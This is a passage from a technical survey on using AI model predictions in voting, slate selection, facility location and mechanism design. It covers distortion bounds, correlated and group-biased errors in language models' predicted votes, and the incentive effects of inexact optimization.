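Lotteries, which pick the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities, make the prediction look less valuable. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) lists the best current results for them. Without any prediction, a lottery can guarantee an expected distortion of 2.1248, and none can guarantee less than 2.1126. The 2.1248 guarantee is nearly as good as the boosted rule's at δ = ⅓ with a correct prediction. However, these lotteries may elect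 a candidate that most voters find unacceptable, and they are hard to explain and audit. Seddighin and Seddighin prove that a lottery between only two candidates can also guarantee an expected distortion below 3, though by an extremely small margin, and that none can guarantee better than 7/3.

### Predictions that are nearly right

A model will often suggest a good candidate that isn't quite the best. Berger and colleagues measure the error η of a prediction by the distance between the predicted candidate and the best one, divided by the average voter's distance from the best one. They prove that the distortion is at most

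(3 − δ + 2δη)/(1 + δ),

and never more than (3 + δ)/(1 − δ).

The first bound follows from how voters remove points. The winner W has points until the end, so voters only remove points from candidates they like no better than W. A voter's distance from W is therefore at most their average distance from the candidates whose points they removed. That average is at most the voter's distance from the best candidate B plus the average distance between B and those candidates, by the triangle inequality.

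To bound the second term, we consider the first-place votes and the extra points for the predicted candidate separately. A first-place vote for a candidate C contributes the distance between B and C. This is at most twice the distance between B and the voter, because the voter is at least as close to C as to B. If all points were first-place votes, the total would be 1 + 2 = 3 times the cost of B, which is the ordinary guarantee. At δ = ⅓, only half of the points are first-place votes, so they add 1 instead of 2. The other half are the extra points, which add nothing if the predicted candidate is B and η/2 otherwise. The distortion at δ = ⅓ is therefore at most 2 + η/2.

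| η | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound at δ = ⅓ | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

So if η is 2 or less, the guarantee with the prediction is no worse than the ordinary guarantee of 3. This threshold is the same for every δ above 0, since the bound equals 3 exactly when η = 2. A higher δ makes the bound fall faster as η drops below 2 and rise faster as it rises above 2.

The bound stops rising because the ballots prevent a very distant candidate from winning. Berger and colleagues show that if the predicted candidate wins, η can be at most 4/(1 − δ), which is 6 at δ = ⅓. If another candidate wins, it would also have won if it had been given the extra points, so the same limit applies to it.

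The allowance depends on how divided the voters are. A suggestion that is off by a given distance has a much smaller η when voters are divided than when they nearly agree, because in a divided population even the best candidate is far from the average voter. Nobody can calculate η from the rankings, so a designer who knows little about the model's accuracy can rely only on the bound for arbitrary predictions.

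Some other rules that use predictions have no such limit. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) studies approval voting guided by a poll of voters' first choices. If the poll attributes a share ε of first choices to the wrong candidates, the distortion is at most the larger of (2 − *k*)/*k* and (3 − *k* − ε)/(1 − *k* − ε), where *k* is a setting of the protocol. At *k* = 0.38, the bound is 4.26 for an exact poll, 4.85 for ε = 0.1 and 17.7 for ε = 0.5. It is smooth but gives no robustness, because it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.62.

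### When voters have values instead of distances

The boosted rule relies on distances. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) instead assumes that each voter divides one unit of value among *m* candidates. The aim is to elect the candidate with the highest total value, and distortion is the highest possible total divided by the winner's total. The best deterministic rule that uses only rankings has a distortion of order *m*², which is achieved by plurality, the rule that elects the candidate with the most first-place votes.

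A correct prediction of the best candidate does not help here. Suppose 100 voters form ten groups of ten, and there are eleven candidates. Each group ranks a different favorite first and candidate O second, and the predicted best candidate is O.

- If the rule elects O, every voter may value only their own favorite. O's total is then 0 and each favorite's is 10, so the distortion is infinite.
- If the rule elects one group's favorite, that group may value all eleven candidates equally, while everybody else divides their value between their first choice and O. The winner's total is then 0.9 and O's is 45.9, about 50 times as much, even though the prediction was right.

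A rule must therefore either risk an unlimited loss or accept a distortion of order *m*², which plurality achieves without a prediction.

If the ballots had reflected distances rather than values, electing O would have been safe. For any group's favorite, the 90 voters outside that group are at least as close to O as to the favorite, so by the triangle inequality O's total distance from the voters is at most 1.22 times the favorite's. Values have no triangle inequality, so we can infer almost nothing about how much people like O from its second place on every ballot.

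Predictions of how much voters value their first choices do help. A rule by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues adds up these predicted values for each candidate, keeps the candidates whose total is at least 1/λ of the highest, and elects the one with the most first-place votes among them. For any λ from 1 to *m*, the number of candidates, the distortion is at most λ*m* if the predictions are right and *m*³/λ in any case. With ten candidates, these bounds are 10 and 1,000 for λ = 1, and both are 100 for λ = 10. No deterministic rule improves on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor, even with a prediction of every voter's value for every candidate.

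Asking voters about their values gives a better guarantee than predicting them. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* describes an earlier result in which asking each voter one question about their values reduces the distortion to order *m*. The rule that uses predicted values achieves order *m* only if the predictions are right. Otherwise, its distortion can be of order *m*³.

Another option is to toss a fair coin between the candidate with the highest predicted total and the plurality winner. On average, this gives at least half the value of either candidate. It isn't safe when the goal is to minimize distance, because a bad candidate's total distance from the voters has no upper limit.

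Full predictions are more useful when *n* people each receive one of *n* items. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues choose the assignment with the highest predicted total value among those that give at least one person their favorite item. This assignment is optimal if the predictions are correct. Otherwise, its distortion is at most *n*², the same order as the best deterministic rule achieves without predictions. If the model predicts only the values of each person's top *k* items, the distortion with correct predictions is at most *n*/*k* + 2.

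### Choosing a location when people may lie

People can misreport their preferences, so a rule should ideally be truthful as well as accurate. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) shows that a rule can use predictions and still be truthful when a community chooses where to build a facility. Each person reports their preferred location, and a model predicts the best one.

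Suppose the locations lie on a line and the aim is to minimize the longest distance from any person to the facility. The mechanism builds at the predicted location if it falls within the range of reported locations, and otherwise at the nearest end of that range. If three people want locations 0, 2 and 10, the best place is 5, and a correct prediction puts the facility there. A prediction of 40 puts it at 10, where the longest distance is 10 instead of 5. The longest distance is never more than twice the optimum. No deterministic truthful mechanism without a prediction can guarantee better, so using the prediction does not weaken the worst-case guarantee in this case.

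Nobody gains by lying, because a person to the left of the facility can only push it further right, and vice versa. Xu and Lu (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Predictions*, warn against a more obvious safeguard against bad predictions, switching to a traditional mechanism whenever the prediction looks wrong, because people may lie to trigger the switch.

For example, suppose a mechanism builds a facility at the predicted location if that location is close to the midpoint of the reported range, and otherwise at the median report. With a prediction of 5, honest reports of 0, 2 and 10 put the facility at 5. If the first person reports −10 instead of 0, the midpoint moves to 0, which is too far from the prediction, so the mechanism builds at the median, 2. The person who lied is now 2 units from the facility instead of 5.

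In two dimensions, a mechanism that uses the prediction and treats each coordinate separately, as before, is optimal when the prediction is right, but its worst case rises from 2 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism that treats people alike can have a lower worst case than this and also do better than 2 with a correct prediction.

To keep the average distance short in two dimensions, the designer can treat the prediction as extra voters. The mechanism adds *cn* copies of the predicted location to the *n* reported ones and takes the median of each coordinate. With no copies, the average distance is at most 1.41 times the optimum. With half as many copies as people (*c* = 0.5), the bound is 1.05 if the prediction is right and 3.16 in the worst case.

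Predictions don't always help this much. According to Xu and Lu, the best deterministic truthful mechanism for placing two facilities on a line guarantees a factor of *n* − 2 without a prediction. Their mechanism uses a prediction and achieves 1 + *n*/2 when it is correct and 2*n* − 1 when it is wrong. For 100 people, the factor is 98 without a prediction, 51 with a correct one and 199 with a wrong one.

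### Selecting peers and matching on a line

Honesty is also a problem when the voters are the candidates. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm study groups whose members nominate one another, from committees to AI systems that judge each other. They require impartiality, which means that members' nominations cannot affect their own chances of being selected. Without a prediction, the best impartial mechanism selects someone who has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most nominated member.

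The mechanism goes through the members in random order and keeps a provisional winner. The next member takes over if they have more nominations from earlier members, not counting any from the provisional winner. Many nominations may not count because they come from members later in the order, so Cembrano and colleagues place the predicted winner at or near the end.

If each member nominates exactly one other, placing the predicted winner last in the order guarantees a winner with the maximum number of nominations when the prediction is right, and at least half the maximum otherwise. A fully random order guarantees two-thirds of the maximum. No impartial mechanism that is optimal for correct predictions can guarantee more than half in the worst case. If members can nominate any number of others, a mechanism that is optimal for correct predictions has no worst-case guarantee.

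The results are more favorable for matching. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (Hastings and Richter, 2026) considers people and items at unknown points on a line, such as children and school places along a road. Each person ranks the items by distance, and a model suggests who should get what. The mechanism produces an optimal matching if the suggestion is right and has a distortion of at most 3 even if it is wrong, which is also the best guarantee possible without a suggestion. If the suggested matching has a distortion of 2, the result has a distortion of at most 2.

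The mechanism first uses the rankings to find a large family of matchings that all have a distortion of at most 3. It works out the order of most of the items along a line from the rankings, and the rough order of the people from their first choices. Some outlying items could be at either end of the line, so the rankings don't determine who should get them. Hastings and Richter prove that the distortion is still at most 3 if these items go to anyone and everybody else is matched from left to right. The mechanism then uses the model's suggestion to choose who gets the outlying items and how to order people with the same first choice.

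Voting gives the model less freedom than this, even if all voters and candidates are on a line. In a contest between two candidates, a candidate with less than half of the votes can have a distortion above 3. Unless there is a tie, only the majority winner is guaranteed a distortion of at most 3, so a rule that keeps this guarantee must elect that candidate whatever the model suggests. To benefit from the model, a voting rule must accept candidates that the rankings alone would rule out, which raises its worst-case distortion above 3.

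### Why the guarantees need real ballots

These guarantees hold no matter how wrong the prediction is, but they can fail if the ballots are wrong. The people concerned supply the rankings, locations and nominations, which either limit the choice to outcomes that cannot be too bad or at least make a bad suggestion lose when enough people oppose it.

This protection disappears if the model also fills in the ballots. Suppose all ten residents are located exactly at the homes statement, but a model predicts that all ten rank the park first and that the park is the best choice. Any reasonable rule then picks the park. The residents' total distance to homes is zero, so the distortion is infinite. Lowering δ doesn't help, because the ballots contain the same mistake as the suggestion.

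PROSE and the earlier slate procedure by Fish and colleagues are in this position, because GPT-4o both writes the statements and predicts the ratings. Neither procedure has a way to detect when the model is wrong about a whole group.

Real votes on options written by a model, as in the Habermas machine, give only partial protection, because all the options may be poor. *Shortlisting* (2026) warns that blindly following predictions when narrowing down a list of options can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome. A procedure therefore needs both real ballots and some options that don't depend on the model.

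### Reserving places for statements people wrote

One way to build in such a fallback is to reserve part of every slate for statements that participants wrote and chose themselves. The procedure could have three steps:

1. Participants write statements and vote for the ones they approve of, before they see anything by a model.
2. These votes alone fill *r* of the *k* places. Each time, the procedure adds the statement with the most approvals from people who don't yet approve of anything on the slate.
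3. A model-based procedure fills the other *k* − *r* places.

The reserved places guarantee that every group of at least *n*/*r* people who all approve of the same participant's statement includes someone who approves of a statement on the slate. Suppose nobody in such a group did. Their shared statement would have been available in every round, so each of the *r* rounds would have added a statement with at least *n*/*r* new supporters. Those rounds would have covered all *n* people, including the group, which is a contradiction. The guarantee holds whatever the model adds in step 3.

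The number of reserved places plays a similar role to δ. With 100 people and ten places, a group of ten would normally deserve a statement. The table shows how large a group must be before each part of the slate protects it.

| Reserved places | Protected by human votes, whatever the model does | Protected by the model's part, if its answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 people | 13 people |
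| 5 | 20 people | 20 people |
| 8 | 13 people | 50 people |

The guarantee for the human part covers only statements that somebody wrote, while the guarantee for the model's part covers every possible statement if that part satisfies balanced justified representation. An organizer could instead hold a vote between a human slate and a model's slate and keep the winner, but participants might then lie in the survey to make the model's slate look bad, as in the facility example.

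Some evidence suggests that the human part would work well. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) selects participants' comments by a score such as civility, while requiring the same kind of protection for groups. In tests on comments about campus protests from the platform Remesh, this requirement significantly improved representation without lowering other measures of conversation quality.

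To choose a single common-ground statement, the organizer can add a few participants' statements to the final ballot, have everyone rank the whole list, and apply the boosted veto rule with the model's favorite as the prediction. At δ = ⅓, the winner's total distance from the participants is then at most five times that of the best human-written statement on the ballot, however bad the model's statements and prediction are. The Habermas machine already asks participants to rank four statements, so ranking one or two more would be little extra work.

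The fallback requires enough real votes, but participants on a large platform see only some of the statements. Lindeboom and colleagues study how to choose a slate from such incomplete ballots. The platform can keep the human part of the slate independent of the model by asking each participant to vote on more statements, or by limiting it to a short list that everybody can read. If the platform has a model guess the missing votes instead, the same errors can affect both parts of the slate.

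## Random errors, repeated questions and errors shared across people

When a model fills in votes that people never cast, some of those votes will be wrong. Whether this makes the outcome wrong depends on how the errors are related. Independent errors partly cancel when a procedure adds up many answers, and repeating the questions removes most of them, but errors shared by a whole group remain. The worst-case bounds for slates are the same for both kinds of error, so they can't show how much better the outcome is when errors are independent.

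### Asking the same question many times

Suppose a model predicts whether a resident would approve of a statement, and each answer is wrong with probability *p*, which is below one half. The procedure asks *m* times and takes the majority answer. If the *m* answers are independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2*m*(1/2 − *p*)²).

To derive this, let *X* be the number of wrong answers. The majority can be wrong only if *X* is at least *m*/2, in which case e^(λ*X*) is at least e^(λ*m*/2) for any positive λ. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore at most the average of e^(λ*X*) divided by e^(λ*m*/2). The answers are independent, so the average of e^(λ*X*) is a product of *m* equal factors, each at most e^(λ*p* + λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. So the probability is at most exp(*m*(λ²/8 − λ(1/2 − *p*))). This is smallest at λ = 4(1/2 − *p*), which gives the bound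 above.

With *p* = 0.3 and 51 repeats, the bound is e^(−4.08), or about 0.017. The exact probability is lower still, about 0.0014.

Repeating each question enough times can make many predictions correct at once. With 100 people and 1,000 statements, there are 100,000 approvals to predict. At *p* = 0.3, asking each question 182 times makes all 100,000 majority answers correct with a probability of at least 95 percent. The number of repeats per question grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions, but this example still requires 18.2 million calls to the model.

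*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) states that this bound requires an oracle that is right more than half the time on every question, by some fixed margin, and whose repeated calls are independent. Wang concludes that language models don't meet these two conditions. Wang also constructs an oracle that draws one answer to each question and repeats it on every later call. If this oracle has a 70 percent chance of being right on the first call, it still has a 70 percent chance after 51 calls.

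An ordinary accuracy test can't detect this problem. A model that is right 70 percent of the time may have a 30 percent chance of error for every resident, or it may always be right about 700 of 1,000 residents and always wrong about the other 300. Taking the majority of 51 calls per resident leaves about one wrong prediction in the first case and 300 in the second. If the model misreads a particular resident in 60 percent of calls, repetition makes the prediction worse, because the majority of 51 calls is wrong 93 percent of the time.

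### Slates from unreliable approvals

Lindeboom and colleagues study random errors in approval ballots. In their model, each recorded approval or disapproval is wrong with the same probability, independently across people, statements and repeats. A slate of statements covers a person if they approve of at least one statement on it, and the aim is to cover as many people as possible. With accurate ballots, repeatedly adding the statement that covers the most new people achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. Lindeboom and colleagues prove that repeating every question preserves this guarantee with high probability, and that no method can achieve this with substantially fewer questions.

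In practice, the rule tolerates random errors without repeated questions. For a consultation on Uber with 1,921 participants and 197 statements, the theorem requires 32 repeats of each question at an error rate of 10 percent. Lindeboom and colleagues ran the rule and a related one with no repeats at that error rate, on 18 datasets from Polis and 100 synthetic ones. The slates of eight statements achieved 95 to 97 percent of the coverage achieved with accurate ballots.

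Missing votes do more damage, especially when combined with errors. When each participant voted on about 20 statements, coverage was 85 to 95 percent of its level with complete ballots. Adding the 10 percent error rate reduced this to 70 to 80 percent, and asking each participant about five times as many statements brought it back to 85 to 95 percent. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers also helps. The number of questions needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements, whereas with a list fixed in advance it grows with the square of the number of statements.

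These experiments show that a slate can survive many wrong votes if the errors are random. However, the errors were independent by design, so the result may not hold for a language model's guesses.

### Virtual democracy

A virtual democracy learns a model of each person's preferences and uses the models to vote on people's behalf. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe one they built with a non-profit that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between two possible destinations for a donation. When a new donation arrives, the system predicts how each of these people would rank hundreds of destinations, then combines the predicted rankings. It predicts about 90 percent of pairwise choices correctly.

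Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assumed that each person's predicted ranking follows the Mallows model, in which a ranking that puts *d* pairs of options in the wrong order has probability proportional to φ^*d*, for some φ between 0 and 1. Under this model, predicted rankings often swap two neighboring options but very rarely move an option from one end to the other.

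For example, suppose 520 people rank five options in the order A, B, C, D, E, and another 480 rank them B, C, D, E, A. Let φ be 1/9, so that the predictions swap any two neighbors 10 percent of the time. In the true rankings, A beats every other option by 520 votes to 480. In the predictions, about 52 of A's supporters appear to prefer B, because they rank the two next to each other. Hardly any of the other 480 appear to prefer A, because they rank A and B at opposite ends. B therefore beats A in the predictions by about 532 to 468.

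Every rule that follows pairwise majorities is vulnerable to this kind of reversal, and more voters make the reversal more certain. These rules include the Schulze rule, which the Habermas machine applies to predicted rankings.

The Borda count is more robust. With five options, it gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on. In the example, A truly has 2,080 points and B has 3,480. With the predicted rankings, these totals average about 2,075 and 3,407, so B stays far ahead. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes each of their scores by only one point, and errors that move an option several places are rare. Kahng and colleagues prove that if the gap between two options' average scores is large enough for the level of noise, the probability that Borda reverses them shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options,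 Borda never reversed a pair when φ was 0.3 or less. With more noise, most reversals were between options with similar scores.

"Robust" here means only that the rule gives the same result as it would with the true rankings. Borda picks B in both cases, even though 520 of the 1,000 people rank A first.

The theorem also requires each person's errors to be independent of everybody else's, because the proof multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the model instead puts B last for all 480 people in the second group and makes no other mistakes. B's score falls from 3,480 to 1,560, and C wins with 2,960. A larger population with the same bias would give the same wrong winner.

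### A thousand predicted approvals

The difference is easiest to see with plain approvals. Suppose a statement passes if more than half of 1,000 residents approve of it, and 520 do. These are 440 of the 900 people in the majority group and 80 of the 100 in the minority group. One model makes independent errors at a rate of 10 percent. Another always counts as opponents 60 of the 80 minority residents who approve. It is right about everyone else.

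| | Truth | Independent errors (average) | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Approvals in the majority | 440 | 442 | 440 |
| Approvals in the minority | 80 | 74 | 20 |
| All approvals | 520 | 516 | 460 |
| All approvals after 51 repeats | 520 | 520 | 460 |

The model with independent errors gets about 100 people wrong, but its total is off by only four on average, and the statement passes about 95 percent of the time. The biased model is more accurate, at 94 percent, but with it the statement fails every time. Repeating the questions corrects the independent errors but not the bias.

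Even independent errors cancel well only when support is near one half. This is a problem for slates, where a statement may need far fewer supporters. For a slate with ten places, 100 of the 1,000 people are enough. A statement that 50 people approve of would receive about 140 predicted approvals, 45 from real supporters and 95 from people the model misread. If the designer knows the error rate, a simple formula recovers the true total of 50, but it doesn't identify which of the 140 are real supporters. A procedure that assigns people to statements needs that information too.

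### Asking several models

Different models' errors overlap in other tasks as well as in forecasting, so taking a vote among models may not correct them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

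*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

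A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability is

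*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20 percent, the probability that both err is 4 percent for independent errors, 8.2 percent for ρ = 0.26 and 9.8 percent for ρ = 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations for pairs from different families and from the same family, respectively, using one method of reading answers from the models' internal activity. The measured rate of joint errors was 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family and only slightly lower, 8.9 percent, for pairs from different families. A more accurate model can therefore be a better choice than a less similar one.

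Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model in a large panel fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2 percent of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. If every model misreads the same resident, no vote among them can give the right answer.

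Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance whether a resident prefers the park to homes and whether the resident prefers homes to the park. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But the check misses a model that consistently reverses the resident's preference, which is what a systematic bias would produce.

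### Which groups the models misread

Those tests mostly concern questions with a correct answer. When models predict votes and opinions, their errors can also cluster by social group. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how survey respondents voted in three US presidential elections, given each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly, but for some groups the predicted vote share was off by 10 points or more. Taking the majority of repeated predictions did not reduce these gaps, and telling the model to be fair could double a group's error.

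Removing gender from the demographic information reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42 percent with Claude and 22 percent with Llama, but removing race raised the average group error by more than 40 percent. A designer therefore can't assume that giving a model less demographic information will make it fairer, and has to test each change.

Stereotyping is one source of such errors. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' predictions with real answers to a US survey and an international one. In the US survey, people's political leaning explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method based on demographics, and the larger models stereotyped at least as much as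 the smallest.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that models often came close to the average answer in a survey but rarely reproduced the differences between groups. In 157 of 164 tests, giving every group the same average answer was at least as accurate as using the model. A model can therefore score well overall and still miss the disagreements that a representative slate is supposed to show.

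Minorities are sometimes, but not always, the worst affected. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found roughly equal accuracy for men and women, and the model underestimated agreement among white respondents more than among the other racial group in the study. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined model-written summaries of opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes life, and found that every model was worse at representing people who considered their own opinion a minority view than at representing everyone else.

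Much of this evidence comes from models that were given only people's demographics. Slate procedures such as PROSE give the model something each person wrote, which should reduce stereotyping. The risk of stereotyping is probably greatest for people who write little, because the model has to infer more about them. The average error in the abortion survey doesn't show whether the errors mainly affected one group.

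### How an early mistake spreads

So far, each wrong answer has counted once, but in a step-by-step procedure it can also affect later steps. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) analyzes this for constraint pruning, which saves queries by skipping any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Suppose a system sorts survey comments by whether they express the same opinion. If it has correctly accepted that A matches B, and the model then wrongly answers that B differs from C, the system also wrongly concludes, without asking, that A differs from C.

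The damage depends on the order of the questions. Take 100 comments that all express the same opinion, which makes 4,950 pairs.

- **One comment first:** The system compares one comment with each of the other 99. A single wrong answer separates one comment from the rest and produces 99 wrong pairs.
- **A chain:** The system compares each comment with the next one in a line. A wrong answer in the middle separates 50 comments from the other 50 and produces 2,500 wrong pairs.

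On average over all 4,950 possible errors, including those on questions the system skips, one wrong answer leads to errors on about 2 pairs in the first case and 34 in the second. A random order falls between the two. When Gui and Shen simulated independent errors at a 10 percent rate, comparing everything with one comment first wrongly separated 17.4 percent of pairs, and a random order 45.8 percent.

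Pruning does not always amplify errors. With simple rules of the form "if X is true, so is Y", a wrong answer that would change *k* facts does so only if its question comes before those about the other *k* − 1. Otherwise, earlier correct answers settle the question and the system skips it. In a random order, the question comes first among the *k* with probability 1/*k*, so on average one fact changes.

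The best order also depends on where the model makes mistakes. In a test with a small Qwen model's real answers about citation records, starting with the most similar pairs worked best because the model seldom erred on them. This order produced 0.85 wrong pairs per wrong answer, but the figure rose to 3.48 when Gui and Shen redistributed the same number of errors at random.

These formulas don't apply directly to procedures that build a slate, because assigning one person to a statement implies nothing about anyone else's ratings. The assignment does change who is left for the next query. In the courtyard example, nine households choose three statements. Without model errors, the process adds vegetables for households 1 to 3, wildflowers for 6 to 8 and "keep it tidy" for the rest. Suppose the model's only mistake is to predict that household 6 rates vegetables at 6 instead of 0.

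1. The process adds the vegetables statement and assigns households 1, 2 and 6 to it.
2. Household 3 is still unassigned, so three households want the play area. The process adds that statement and assigns households 3, 4 and 5 to it.
3. Only households 7 and 8 still want wildflowers, which is one too few. The process adds "keep it tidy" for households 7, 8 and 9.

Households 6, 7 and 8 all rate wildflowers at 3 or higher and nothing on the slate above 1, so the slate violates balanced justified representation. The model predicted all of the ratings from households 7 and 8 correctly, but one wrong answer about household 6 kept the wildflowers statement off the slate. A larger group would have been safer, because if household 9 had also rated wildflowers at 3, the process would have added that statement in the last step.

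The strike-out procedure for common-ground statements is less fragile because a wrong strike removes only one of thousands of statements, and the next person still strikes their own least favorite.

Repeating questions can protect a step-by-step procedure if errors are independent, but it has to make every step reliable. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that when a process commits to each answer and gets no later sign of a mistake, the number of calls per step must in the worst case grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For 300 yes-or-no questions with an error rate of 30 percent, the majority-vote bound gives 109 calls per question for a 95 percent chance that every answer is right. A perfect check after each step removes the logarithmic factor.

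In a slate procedure, the best available check is to ask the person. If the process had asked household 6 to confirm its interest in vegetables before assigning it, the chain of errors would have stopped there. Asking also catches systematic errors, but only where the model wrongly counts someone as a supporter. To find supporters the model has overlooked, the procedure would also have to ask some of the people it was about to pass over.

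## Strategic participants and attacks on the model

Asking people to confirm what a model predicted about them helps only if they answer honestly. Someone who knows how a procedure works may misstate their preferences to get a better outcome, and someone who knows that a language model will read their answer may write it to steer the model. Decades of economic research on misstated preferences show how a fallible model can give people a reason to lie.

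### Why inexact optimization rewards lying

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the best-known way to give people an incentive to report honestly. Each person reports how much money each option is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the option with the highest total. It then sets payments so that each person's payoff equals the chosen option's total value to the group, minus an amount that their own report can't change. If a person reports honestly, the mechanism picks the option that maximizes this total value, so lying can't increase their payoff.

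In a VCG auction of a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) shows what happens if the mechanism doesn't find the best option. Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A faulty algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder for the third-highest bid, so if everyone bids honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. But if Alice bids only $1.5 million, she becomes the second-highest bidder and pays $1 million for an item worth twice as much to her. Bob then wants to bid less than Alice, and so on. No bid is best regardless of what the others do, and even Carol may end up with the item.

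More reasonable algorithms have the same problem. Nisan and Ronen prove that when bidders can bid on bundles of items, VCG payments make the auction truthful only if the algorithm always achieves the highest total value within some fixed set of outcomes. If that set leaves out some allocations, the auction will sometimes fail to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) notes that most approximation algorithms don't optimize exactly over a fixed set.

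The repair is to choose a smaller set of outcomes in advance and optimize over it exactly. For example, the auction can sell all items as one lot to the bidder who values it most. This auction is truthful and easy to compute, but with ten bidders and twenty items it guarantees only a tenth of the highest possible total value.

A group can apply the same idea by having a language model write a list of options before anybody reports their values. An ordinary program then picks the option with the highest total reported value. If the list is poor, the group gets a worse outcome, but nobody gains a reason to lie. If the model instead writes new options in response to the reports, the set of outcomes is no longer fixed, so the proof doesn't apply.

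Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" for algorithms that can't be repaired this way. Bidders report their values and may also suggest other inputs for the algorithm to try. The mechanism keeps whichever result has the highest total according to the reported values. Alice could honestly report $2 million and ask the mechanism to try $1.5 million as well. The second run gives her the item, which raises the total from $1.7 million to $2 million, so the mechanism adopts it. A bidder who thinks a lie would help can therefore have the mechanism test it. This gives bidders a reason to be honest, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism is truthful, because a lie that the bidder didn't think of might still have helped.

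### How much a lie can gain

If the algorithm is only slightly inexact, a lie can't gain much. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, consider algorithms that always achieve at least 1/(1 + ε) of the highest possible total value *V*. With VCG payments, a person's payoff is the total value achieved, minus an amount they can't influence. The most a lie can do is raise this total to *V*, so the gain is at most

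*V* − *V*/(1 + ε) = ε*V*/(1 + ε).

This bound requires the full VCG payments. In the example with Alice, losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, so her lie gains her $1 million even though the algorithm's mistake costs the group only $300,000. With the same faulty algorithm, the full formula would pay her $700,000 when Bob wins, so lying would raise her payoff by $300,000, to $1 million.

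The bound is also weak for large groups, because it grows with the total value to the group rather than the value to one person. If 1,000 residents each value the best option at $100, an algorithm that is within 1 percent of the optimum could let one of them gain up to $990 by lying. Kothari and colleagues note that they bound only the liar's gain, and that the harm to the group could be larger.

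A better bound is possible if the model only estimates what each option is worth to each person, and an ordinary program picks the option with the highest total estimate and computes VCG payments from the estimates. The following argument is original to this reference. Suppose the list of options is fixed, the model estimates each person's values from that person's text alone, and an honest text leads to estimates within β dollars of the truth. Then a person can gain at most 2β dollars by lying.

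If the estimates of an honest person's values are within β of the true values, that person can gain at most 2β by lying. Let *v*(*k*) be the true value of option *k* to the person and *F*(*k*) the total estimate for everyone else. The person's payoff is *v*(*k*) + *F*(*k*), minus an amount they can't influence. If they are honest, the program maximizes the same sum with an estimate in place of *v*(*k*). That estimate may be β too high for the chosen option and β too low for the best one, so honesty leaves the person at most 2β below their best option on the list. A lie can't change *F* or add options, so it can't gain them more than that. If estimates are within $10, for example, the limit is $20, however many people take part.

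This argument fails if the model reads everybody's text in one prompt, because a lie can then change the estimates for other people too.

### Voting without payments

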